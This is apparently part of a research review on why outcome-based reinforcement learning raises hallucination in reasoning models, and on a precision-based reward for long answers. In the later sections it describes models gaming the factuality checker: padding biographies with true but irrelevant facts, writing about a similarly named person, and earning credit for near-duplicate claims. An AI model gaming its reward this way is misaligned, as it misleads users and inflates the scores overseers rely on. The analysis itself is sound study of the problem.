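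Their main target is benchmarks, and they found that nine of ten popular ones gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose that a test should state a confidence threshold $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.9$ the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure would expect to lose a point by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1). A training reward has a more direct effect than a benchmark, because it changes the model itself, while a benchmark influences which models developers choose to release.

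OpenAI's paper also traces the wrong guesses to pretraining, which leaves a model unreliable on facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory implies that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Reinforcement learning can therefore raise a model's error rate without teaching it anything false, just by making it less likely to withhold guesses it could already have made.

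Suppose a model trained with GRPO answers a question four times, with one right answer, two wrong answers and one "I don't know". The abstention earns 0 like the wrong answers, so it gets the same negative advantage. Abstention becomes rarer because only attempts can get a positive advantage. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a question that it never gets right, so training discourages abstention only on questions that it sometimes gets right. That effect has to generalize for the model to abstain less on questions that it can't answer.

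Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether training on checkable answers has this effect. They trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition maths problems, using the correct-or-zero reward with PPO, GRPO's predecessor. Before and after training, they gave the models unanswerable questions, with a prompt that allowed them to refuse by replying "I don't know", and counted the refusals. Refusals fell for every model on all three sets of questions. On maths problems that people had labelled unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. Even before training, no model refused more than about 20% of the time on average across the three sets.

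They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, which OpenAI's o3-mini made by, for example, deleting a key condition or making it vague. On those problems, "I don't know" earned a reward of 1 and any other answer earned 0. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model refused to answer after training.

| Model | Maths, standard training | Maths, with 10% unanswerable | Factual, standard training | Factual, with 10% unanswerable |
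|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The two runs differed only in a tenth of the problems and the reward for them, so the change in reward very probably caused the difference. Because all the training was on maths, the factual columns also support step 4, at least for short questions. The models' accuracy on solvable maths problems mostly fell by 5 points or less, though a few losses were larger, up to 10 points.

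The experiment is weaker evidence about whether a model can tell what it doesn't know. The factual questions, such as "where are all aliens located?", have no answer for anyone. A model can learn to spot such questions without learning to notice that it doesn't know when a particular chemist was born. The modified reward doesn't teach the model to notice such gaps, because "I don't know" still earns 0 on a solvable problem that the model can't solve. For answerable questions, Song, Shi and Zhao measured accuracy only in maths, so a model that refuses 99% of unanswerable factual questions might also refuse many answerable ones.

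*KARL* (2026) comes closer to the problem of missing knowledge because its training questions are ordinary factual ones. A correct-or-zero reward produced high accuracy but eliminated abstention. A three-way reward that treated abstentions separately from wrong answers restored abstention but pushed accuracy well below that of the untrained model. *KARL* also describes an "abstention trap", in which a model learns early in training to abstain on everything. These results suggest that abstention depends heavily on the reward and that restoring it at the right rate is hard.

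Other groups have found similar effects. *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, a position paper (Ravikumar, 2026), describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on school maths problems made models more likely to call unavailable software tools, although the training involved no tools. It also reports that Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training worsened abstention by an average of 24% across 20 datasets, based on only two pairs of models.

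None of this work tested long answers, and Ravikumar considers scoring abstention in them an open problem. OpenAI's paper counts a long answer as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, but acknowledges that treating hallucination as a matter of degree would be more natural.

### Li and Ng's three theorems

Li and Ng conclude that three theorems about the correct-or-zero reward together explain why outcome-based training leads to hallucination. The theorems cover noisy updates, the need for randomness, and models that get stuck on wrong answers.

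The theorem about noise concerns the basic policy-gradient update, which multiplies the reward for an answer by the change to the network that would make that answer more likely. Suppose the model gets a training question right with probability $p$. With probability $p$ the update is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*|x)$, where $y^*$ is the correct answer, and otherwise it is zero. The mean update is therefore $p$ times that gradient, and the mean of its squared length is $p$ times the squared length of the gradient. Subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance:

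$$p(1-p)\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*|x)\|^2$$

Li and Ng write that this variance is extremely high when $p$ is small. That is wrong if "variance" has its usual meaning and the gradient's length stays about the same. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and only about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01, so the variance shrinks as correct answers become rare. What grows is the noise relative to the signal. The standard deviation divided by the mean is

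$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

which is 1 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 10 when $p$ is 0.01. Li and Ng's proof does make this weaker point, describing updates that are almost always zero with an occasional large jump.

This kind of noise makes learning slow and erratic on hard problems, but it has no preferred direction, so it gives no reason to expect false statements in particular. The formula also leaves out GRPO's comparison between answers. In GRPO, wrong answers do produce an update whenever another answer in the group is right, although at $p = 0.01$ only about 4% of groups of four contain a right answer.

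The theorem about randomness concerns entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. Li and Ng reason that a model that rarely finds the right answer has to keep trying unexplored ones. They require each unexplored output to keep at least some small probability $\epsilon$, which keeps the entropy above a minimum. They argue that a model with high entropy is more likely to hallucinate.

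The weak point in Li and Ng's argument is the exploration requirement, which they assume and don't derive from the reward. Exploration would be useful to the model, but that doesn't mean training preserves it. Maximising expected reward tends to concentrate probability on answers that have already succeeded. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) includes a control for "entropy collapse", the tendency of reinforcement learning to narrow a model's outputs.

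The theorem about getting stuck is the simplest to derive. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, its reward is always 0, so its updates are 0 and it keeps giving that answer. Li and Ng call this state a spurious local optimum, although it is a flat region at the lowest possible reward. The result is exact for a model that always gives the wrong answer and approximate for one that almost always does.

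The flat-region argument explains why errors persist better than it explains why they increase. Under the basic update, wrong answers earn no reward and so aren't reinforced, which means that training doesn't move a model into the flat region if it starts elsewhere. The argument also fits awkwardly with the entropy argument, in which the model hallucinates because it spreads its guesses too widely rather than because it has settled on a single wrong answer. Both could happen on different questions, but the theorems don't show which to expect on a given question.

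The larger gap is that each theorem concerns only the questions in the training set, where the failure is a wrong solution to a maths problem. Explaining false claims in a long answer, such as a biography, also requires assuming that noise, entropy or stuck answers on maths problems change how the same model recalls facts, which the theorems don't show. Li and Ng's remedy, a reward for the truth of individual reasoning steps, might work for other reasons, so its success wouldn't show that this assumption is true.

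Four of the six reasoning models in Li and Ng's comparison are distilled models. They had no reinforcement learning of their own, so none of the three theorems applies to their training. They could have picked up bad habits by imitating R1's text, but that would be a different explanation from the one the theorems offer.

### Training pipelines

Yao and colleagues studied whether the order and type of training matter. They grouped released reasoning models by whether they were trained with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning or with only one of the two, and compared each model with a non-reasoning counterpart. The table shows the percentage of short questions answered correctly, with the counterpart's score before the arrow.

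| Training | Reasoning model | Counterpart | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| | Qwen3-32B, thinking on | Same model, thinking off | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| | GLM-4-Z1-9B | GLM-4-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| | GLM-4-Z1-32B | GLM-4-32B-Base | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B-Base | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
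| | DeepMath-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| | DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Fine-tuning alone (distillation) | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
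| | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B-Base | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

Models trained with the full pipeline improved slightly, by 0.6 to 4.7 points. Of the models trained with reinforcement learning alone, the two smaller ones had large losses on TriviaQA. The distilled models lost 0.4 to 2.8 points on average across the two tests, except for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which lost 9.6. Yao and colleagues conclude that the full pipeline reduces hallucination and that either half alone increases it.

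That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. Yao and colleagues trained no models themselves and acknowledge that a proper test would control the data, the number of steps and the settings. In the group with the full pipeline, only GLM-4-Z1-32B is compared with a base model. R1 is compared with V3, which is not an earlier version of it. The Qwen3-32B comparison uses the same network with thinking on and off, so it measures the effect of thinking at answer time, not of training. Full pipelines also tend to include material other than reasoning. R1's second round of fine-tuning, for example, included non-reasoning examples, which may have helped it answer factual questions.

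The most direct comparison is between the two reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B. Reinforcement learning alone lowered the TriviaQA score by 5.6 points and the SimpleQA score by 3.8, while distillation lowered them by 1.1 and 2.3. This suggests that reinforcement learning without fine-tuning is the riskier choice, but it is only one comparison, and different teams trained the two models on different data.

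These scores also don't separate false answers from missing ones. Yao and colleagues found that some models repeated themselves until they ran out of space, or gave a final answer that contradicted their own reasoning. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero's fall from 45.4% to 15.5% could therefore include many questions on which it gave no usable answer. Failing to answer lowers a model's TriviaQA score without adding false claims.

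R1 had the full pipeline and gained on both short tests, yet its precision on long answers was about 10 points lower than V3's. The type of pipeline therefore can't account for the long-answer results, even if it predicts the short ones well. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers still debate whether models with the full pipeline hallucinate more.

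### Miscalibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Such a model can use its confidence to leave out doubtful claims. If reasoning training makes confidence a poor guide to accuracy, the model will include weak guesses alongside solid facts without distinguishing them.

Yao and colleagues tested this on TriviaQA by asking each question ten times. They used the share of answers that matched the most common one as the model's confidence and compared it with how often that answer was correct. The average gap between the two is the expected calibration error, where 0 is perfect. The error rose by 0.042 for DeepMath-Zero (to 0.156), by 0.073 for Qwen3-14B (to 0.183) and by 0.015 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (to 0.127). It fell from 0.146 to 0.12 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had the full pipeline.

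The pattern matches the accuracy results, which may partly explain it. If a model becomes less accurate but repeats itself as consistently as before, its calibration error usually rises. Miscalibration could then be a symptom of worse recall. Four models are also too few to show that the type of training makes the difference.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether the models still carried information about their uncertainty internally, even if their answers didn't reflect it. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to predict at the end of a question whether the model would answer it correctly. They report that the probe's accuracy fell by 16 to 38 points for models with only half of the pipeline, and rose by 2.7 and 4.0 points for two models with the full one. They conclude that the models with half of the pipeline had lost the information itself.

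The reported numbers don't support this. Nine of the ten probe accuracies match the models' own TriviaQA scores in the table above to the decimal. For MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, both are 15.5%. The probe chooses between "correct" and "incorrect", so random guessing would score about 50%, and always predicting "incorrect" for this model would score about 84.5%. The TriviaQA scores most likely ended up in the wrong table. A broken probe that always predicted "correct" would also score close to the model's accuracy, but nine exact matches would be surprising because Yao and colleagues tested the probe on a random fifth of the questions. In either case, the probe accuracies don't show whether the models know when they are uncertain, and the calibration errors are the only usable evidence here.

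### False statements that training rewards

Atmakuru and Goyal tested a more specific mechanism in the best-controlled experiment on how verifiable-answer rewards affect false statements. When a chain of thought contains a false statement but still reaches the right answer, GRPO reinforces the false statement along with the rest, so the model should become more likely to repeat it.

Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models on questions with known answers, using 3,609 questions from each of two datasets. One was TriviaQA, and the other asked about stories and articles that the models had first studied in an additional round of pretraining. During training, GPT-4.1-mini picked out a false statement from a chain of thought that had reached the right answer and made it one of four options in a multiple-choice question. The researchers then measured how often the model chose that option before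 the training update and at later checkpoints.

After training, the models chose the false statement 4.83 percentage points more often on average. The increase was only 0.17 points for false statements that the models had produced on questions outside the training set. Reinforcement learning tends to make models more confident in general, but the difference between these increases indicates that the reward itself caused the models to absorb the statements. The probability that the models assigned to these statements also rose, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on the multiple-choice format.

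On TriviaQA, models absorbed false statements that they later withdrew in the same chain of thought almost exactly as strongly as those they let stand, with an average difference of 0.08 points. This follows from GRPO, which gives the withdrawn sentence and its correction the same advantage. A small KL penalty, with the coefficient of 0.001 used for R1, lowered the effect by only about half a point on the story questions. The statements also remained after a second pass through the training data.

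The effect was larger for harder questions, where fewer of the model's attempts were right. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that GRPO's normalisation is responsible. When a share $q$ of the answers in a group is right, each right answer gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

This expression is about 2.65 when one answer out of eight is right and about 0.38 when seven are. A false statement in the only right answer therefore gets about seven times as much reinforcement as one in any of seven right answers. The expression has the same form as the relative noise in Li and Ng's analysis, but here it does lead to an explanation of false facts, because the training text contains them.

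The experiment also links this mechanism to abstention. When Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one of the wrong options with "none of the above", which was then the correct choice, the models picked it 7.23 points less often after the update. They found no consistent change of this kind for false statements outside the training set.

These results have three limits as evidence about long answers. First, all the training questions were about facts or stories, whereas a chain of thought about algebra contains few claims about the world for a model to learn. Atmakuru and Goyal note that developers do use factual questions in this kind of training, but the mechanism can't explain much about a model trained only on maths and code. Second, the same process should also reinforce true statements in successful chains of thought, so the overall share of true claims may not fall. Third, Atmakuru and Goyal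 point out that a model that chooses a false statement from a list wouldn't necessarily make that claim in free text.

### The causes that best fit long answers

Lost abstention is the explanation with the strongest support. In controlled training, the reward made models abstain less, and the effect carried over from maths to other kinds of question. This explanation also fits QwQ, which made many more claims than Qwen-2.5-32B, most of the additional ones unsupported. Lost abstention could account for both QwQ's longer answers and its higher error rate per claim, because a model that stops leaving out doubtful details makes more claims, and the added ones are the most likely to be wrong. It could also apply to o3, which abstained much less than o1 on short questions, but OpenAI didn't publish the number of claims in o3's long answers from memory.

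Reduced caution explains R1 less well. A model that had only become less cautious should have kept its good claims and added bad ones, but R1 seems to have replaced some good claims with bad ones. Miscalibration could cause that, but Yao and colleagues didn't report R1's calibration, and calibration had improved in the one full-pipeline model they measured.

Another possible cause is the reward models for helpfulness in R1's training, rather than the training on checkable answers. If they ranked R1's long answers above V3's, as GPT-4o did, they could have rewarded specific and confident claims whether or not they were true. This is speculation, but it would explain how R1 could improve on short questions and get worse on long ones.

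Thinking longer at answer time is unlikely to raise false claims by itself. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on synthetic worlds whose true state is known, and varies how much the models think. GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 4.8% both with thinking off and at its high setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 7.2% with thinking off to 8.1% at its maximum, with most of the increase on questions about cause and effect. The benchmark doesn't test memory of real facts, but the small differences are consistent with the result for DeepSeek-V3.1, whose error rate on rare facts hardly depended on whether thinking was on. Any damage from training would affect both modes, because they use the same network.

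A fairly simple experiment would settle most of this. A developer could train a model on maths with a correct-or-zero reward and count the supported and unsupported claims in its long answers before and after. A second run would replace 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones, as Song, Shi and Zhao did. If lost abstention is the main cause, the first run should add mostly unsupported claims, and the second should avoid many of them. If the share of false claims rises by the same amount in both runs, neglect or some effect of the updates themselves would be a more likely cause.

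## A reward for precision, detail and relevance

A correct-or-zero reward gives a model no reason to leave out a claim it doubts. Chen and colleagues built a reward that discourages such claims by counting the supported and unsupported claims in each long answer the model writes during reinforcement learning. They describe it as the first such recipe for long answers. They used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters that normally answers without a chain of thought, to reason before answering.

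### How the training works

The method needs questions that call for facts. Chen and colleagues first tried using a language model to pick such questions out of WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, but the model selected many poor ones. So they had Llama 4 write 7,000 new questions, using real user prompts and some LongFact questions from outside the test set as examples. One new question asks why some materials conduct electricity better than others, and another asks how OLED and QLED screens differ. The team used 3,000 of the questions for fine-tuning and 4,000 for reinforcement learning.

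For the fine-tuning stage, the researchers wrote two examples of careful reasoning by hand, about the Haymarket Riot of 1886 and the Pech Merle cave in France. Each chain of thought goes through the known details, double-checks names and dates, and drops whatever remains doubtful. The Haymarket answer, for example, leaves out the rally's start time, possibly around 7:30pm, because it is uncertain. With these examples in its prompt, Llama wrote ten answers to each of the 3,000 questions. VeriScore scored them, and the most precise answer to each question became the training example.

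In the reinforcement learning stage, the model goes through the 4,000 questions once and writes four answers to each. GRPO reinforces the answers that score above their group's average. VeriScore checks only the final answer, so the model can write down a doubtful date in its chain of thought, reconsider it and leave it out of the answer without lowering its score. But when an answer scores above the average, GRPO also reinforces any false statements in its chain of thought.

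The checker in this stage was a faster version of VeriScore that uses Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to extract and judge claims. For the final tests, Chen and colleagues used the original VeriScore, which has its own models for both jobs. This makes it less likely that the trained model had only learned the quirks of one checker, although both versions look claims up in Google Search in the same way.

### The reward formula

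For an answer in the right format, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \ln(1+F) + \mu J$$

- $F$ is the number of claims in the answer that VeriScore finds supported.
- $T$ is the total number of claims it extracts.
- $J$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 if not.
- $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are fixed weights for detail and relevance.

An output that doesn't put the chain of thought and the answer in their proper tags gets −1, which is lower than any correctly formatted answer can score.

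The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids a division by zero when an answer contains no claims. The extra 1 also makes longer answers score higher at equal precision, as Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, an independent attempt to reproduce this and four other methods. An answer whose claims are all supported has a precision of 1, but this term gives it 0.5 if it contains one claim, 0.91 if it contains ten and 0.98 if it contains fifty.

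The second term rewards detail, with diminishing returns. Going from 10 to 20 supported claims adds about 0.65 to the logarithm, while going from 40 to 50 adds only 0.22.

The judge for the third term is the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It writes its own answer to the question, then chooses between that answer and the trained model's. It is instructed to ignore length and not to check facts, so the term measures whether the trained model's answers are still as helpful as they were before training.

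In their main model, Chen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0, which turned off the detail term, and $\mu$ to 0.1, so a win with the judge was worth 0.1. In an answer with 30 claims, replacing an unsupported claim with a supported one adds 1/31, or about 0.03, so one win counted for about as much as three corrected claims.

### When another claim pays

Suppose an answer has $F$ supported claims out of $T$, and the model could add one more claim that has probability $p$ of being supported. With $\lambda = 0$ and no change in the judge's verdict, the expected reward goes from $F/(T+1)$ to $(F+p)/(T+2)$. The second is larger when

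$$p > \frac{F}{T+1}$$

Adding a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim is more likely to be supported than the current value of the precision term. With $F = 20$ and $T = 30$, that value is 20/31, or about 0.65. Under a correct-or-zero reward, any guess that might be correct raises the expected reward.

The detail term lowers the bar. A supported claim then also adds $\lambda\,[\ln(F+2) - \ln(F+1)]$, and the break-even probability becomes

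$$p^* = \frac{F/(T+1)}{1 + \lambda\,(T+2)\,\ln\frac{F+2}{F+1}}$$

For the same answer, this gives about 0.64 with $\lambda = 0.01$ and about 0.56 with $\lambda = 0.1$. The model doesn't calculate this, but among the four answers to a question, those with claims below the threshold score lower on average than those without them, and GRPO trains the model toward the higher-scoring answers.

The threshold depends on the rest of the answer. Based on average figures for the untrained Llama, it was about 0.25 on biographies and about 0.59 on LongFact, so a claim with a 30% chance of being right would have raised the expected reward in a biography and lowered it in a LongFact answer. At the start of training, the threshold for including a guess is therefore lowest on the subjects the model knows least about.

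That tolerance shrinks as training removes the worst guesses. Take a biography with 10 claims that each have a 70% chance of being supported and 30 that each have a 10% chance. About 10 of the 40 should be supported, for a precision term of 0.24. If the model drops the 30 weak claims, 7 of the remaining 10 should be supported, and the term rises to 0.64. A new claim then needs a 64% chance of being supported to be worth including.

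Throughout, $p$ is the chance that VeriScore finds support for a claim, which is not the same as the chance that it is true.

### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

The trained model had higher precision than the original Llama in all six tests. The table shows the figures before and after training, and how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer.

| Test | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
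|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% → 79.4% | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3% → 70.3% | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2% → 79.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biography | 25.9% → 47.1% | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8% |
| Factory | 22.2% → 54.8% | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1% |
| FactBench | 53.3% → 77.1% | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8% |
| Average | 45.0% → 68.1% | 23.5 → 29.0 | 54.4% |

The hallucination rate fell by 23.1 points on average, while the number of supported claims rose by 23%. (The six "before" figures for supported claims average 24.1, not 23.5, which would make the rise about 20%.) Unsupported claims halved, from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer.

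Chen and colleagues illustrate the change with a question about the Bellevue Hospital Center in New York. The untrained model invented a founder, an exact founding date and an annual number of emergency visits. The trained model left out the founder and the number of visits, and gave the street address, which the untrained model hadn't mentioned. It also made some claims that are hard to get wrong, such as that the hospital had adapted to the city's needs over the years.

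The number of supported claims barely rose on LongFact and FAVA. It rose most on Factory, the set of hard prompts, from about 8 to 20 per answer, although the model had no documents to learn from. The total number of claims there, calculated by division, stayed at roughly 35 to 37 per answer. The model may have recalled facts that it previously got wrong or left out, or it may have replaced specific claims with safer general ones. Factory was also the only test on which GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's answers. That fits the second explanation, though the trained model's win rate of 47.1% is close to even.

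Nearly half of the gain in precision came before any reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning alone raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims fell by about a quarter, to 17.5. Choosing the most precise of ten answers tends to select short ones. GRPO then raised precision by another 12.2 points and brought the number of supported claims above its level before fine-tuning.

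As a baseline, Chen and colleagues tried Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) after the same fine-tuning. DPO learns from pairs of answers collected beforehand, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Its precision was 67.8%, nearly the same as GRPO's, but it had 25.7 supported claims and a win rate of only 37.8%. Part of this gap arises because the DPO pairs reflected precision alone, while the GRPO reward also included the judge. A GRPO run with the precision term alone had a precision of 69.7%, 30.0 supported claims and a win rate of 43.5%. Reinforcement learning on fresh answers still comes out ahead in this fairer comparison, but by less.

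The experiment doesn't show how much the chain of thought contributes. Chen and colleagues did not train a second Llama to answer directly under the same reward, so the gains could have come from the reward alone. They also did not train a model that already reasons. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to reason about facts, but not that this training would repair R1 or QwQ after heavy training on maths and code. The paper has no maths or code test, so it can't show whether the model got worse at other things.

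As in the tests of QwQ and R1, no people checked the answers. A small audit by Amatya and colleagues gives some reassurance. Two of them independently labelled 300 claims from their own models' answers. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If those rates hold for Chen and colleagues' model, nearly all the claims VeriScore accepted are supported, and the model's true precision is higher than 68.1%. But the audited models had trained only briefly against VeriScore or not at all, and longer training gives a model more chances to learn to exploit the checker's mistakes.

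### What each term of the reward does

Chen and colleagues repeated the training with different weights. All figures are averages over the six tests.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported | Unsupported | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
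| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Chen and colleagues warn mainly that a reward for precision makes answers shorter and less detailed, since one correct fact is much easier to produce than fifty. Surprisingly, the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 in the precision-only run. The extra 1 in the denominator probably helped, because it makes a one-claim answer worth only half as much as a long accurate one. Precision without the extra 1 might well have shortened the answers, but the table has no such run. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers only 43.5% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to facts that were less relevant to the question.

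Adding the detail term without the judge improved both factual measures but lowered the win rate. Chen and colleagues examined these answers and found that the model had inflated its scores with general statements that were correct but less pertinent. It had the best factual scores in the table and the lowest win rate in GPT-4o's comparisons.

The detail term is very unlikely to have caused that difference by itself. With $\lambda = 0.01$, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, while the higher precision adds about 0.04. So the padded answers would have scored higher under the precision-only reward too, but the precision-only run had not learned to write them. The table has a single run for each setting, so some of the differences between its rows may be chance.

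A weight of 0.1 is large enough to change the model's answers. With it, the model made 15 more supported claims and 6 more unsupported claims per answer than the main model, so about 71% of the additional claims were supported. This agrees with the arithmetic above. For an answer like the main model's, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.1 lowers the break-even probability from about 0.71 to 0.62, so adding claims with probabilities between those values starts to increase the expected reward. The win rate fell below 50% again.

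The judge's term raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% but lowered precision by 1.6 points. Chen and colleagues consider both the main model and the run with $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\mu = 0.1$ reasonable, depending on whether users want directly relevant answers or fuller ones.

### Padding with true but irrelevant facts

The clearest case of padding comes from an early experiment. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could offer information on immigration law. It then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and plenty of detail, but it contained only one fact about Wildes.

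The formula shows why this raises the reward. Suppose a model is certain to get one fact about a person right and could guess nine more, each with a 40% chance of being right.

- If it states the one fact and stops, the precision term is 1/2, or 0.50.
- If it adds the nine guesses, the expected value is 4.6/11, or about 0.42.
- If it adds ten safe facts about the person's profession, the value is 11/12, or about 0.92.

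A reward of 0.1 from the judge is too small to make up for that difference. Padding also means that other claims must be more likely to be right to raise the score. Once the precision term is at 0.92, adding a claim about the person that is 85% likely to be right would lower the score.

The judge's term must therefore affect mainly other questions. Most of the training prompts ask about things like screens and aquifers, which a model can write about accurately while staying on the subject. If two such answers have similar precision, the judge's term decides which gets the higher reward, even with a weight of 0.1. This would explain how a small weight could raise the average win rate by 11 points without removing the incentive to pad answers on obscure subjects.

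Amatya and colleagues found the same behaviour when they trained their own version without the judge. Their model had no information about the garden designer Diego Suarez. When asked for his biography, it described what garden designers do and earned 0.93 on the precision term. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it wrote about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and earned 0.67. The researchers also noticed that VeriScore counts near-duplicate claims separately, so a model can get credit twice for calling someone a community leader in two sentences.

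They then measured how common this is by having a language model label each supported claim as relevant or irrelevant to the prompt. In their version trained with the judge, the reward rose with the number of irrelevant claims, and 36% of biographies contained at least one. The reward may not be the cause, because the other methods that wrote long answers had similar or higher rates, up to about 46%. About 12% of the untrained Llama's supported claims in biographies were irrelevant, against 11% for the trained version, and on AlpacaFact the shares were 20% and 25%. These shares are upper limits, because the human annotators confirmed only 55% of the "irrelevant" labels. The reward does favor padding, but this short training run had little effect on how much the model padded.

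*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* removes some of the incentive with a different design. It rewards a model for covering a checklist of verified facts that the base model already knows, and for being accurate within that checklist. A separate term discourages false claims outside it. If the checklist is about Leon Wildes, ten facts about immigration law would earn nothing for coverage. The drawback is that a person or program must prepare a checklist for every training question.

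### An independent re-run

Amatya and colleagues trained the same Llama model with the same 3,000 fine-tuning examples and most of the same questions, but got much smaller gains. The reward barely changed during training. Precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on AlpacaFact, while the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 on biographies and from 20.0 to 18.1 on AlpacaFact.

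This is weak evidence against the method, because the re-run used far less training. It stopped after 400 steps, about 11% of the original, and updated only a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter), whereas Chen and colleagues updated the whole network. The original run used 40 high-end graphics processors and the re-run used two or three. Amatya and colleagues predicted beforehand that their result would fall well below the published one, and they say their run shows the limits of a tenth of the training, not of the method. The method does take a lot of computing power to reproduce.

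Their first run also omitted the judge's term by mistake. When they repeated it with the full reward, the term had no measurable benefit. That doesn't contradict the 11-point effect in the ablation, since neither of their runs moved far from its starting point.

The side effects on short questions are more worrying. The untrained Llama declined to answer 81% of a sample of SimpleQA questions, and the trained version declined 41%. Its share of correct answers rose from 3.4% to 5.2%, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted halved, from 18.1% to 8.9%. On TruthfulQA its accuracy fell from 41.6% to 23.1%. Almost all of this change was already present after the fine-tuning stage, probably because the prompt used to produce the fine-tuning examples asked for as many specific details as possible. That instruction suits long answers but not short questions, where the model should often say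 "I don't know". The model also rarely used the trained format on short questions (6% of the time on SimpleQA), so these figures describe its behavior well outside the setting it had learned. Chen and colleagues did not test short questions, so it isn't known whether their fully trained model has the same problem.

### The same reward on models that already reason

At least one study in 2026 tested this kind of reward directly on trained reasoning models. *Only Say What You Know* used it as a baseline on three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and on Llama-3.1-8B, which was first fine-tuned to reason. The scores are VeriScore's $F_1$, averaged over five tests.

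| Model | Before | After training with the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 |

The reward improved Llama by 6.4 points and did almost nothing for the smaller Qwen3 models. Qwen3-4B started slightly below Llama, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain the difference. Some of Llama's gain may come from the fine-tuning that taught it to reason, as nearly half of the precision gain did in Chen and colleagues' experiment. A model with an established way of reasoning may also be harder to change by training on a few thousand questions.

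The results in this table have limitations. The researchers who ran the baseline were proposing a competing method, so they had less reason to tune it. Their version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, a step Chen and colleagues avoided. The table is still the best available evidence on whether the reward can repair a reasoning model, and the effect it shows is small.

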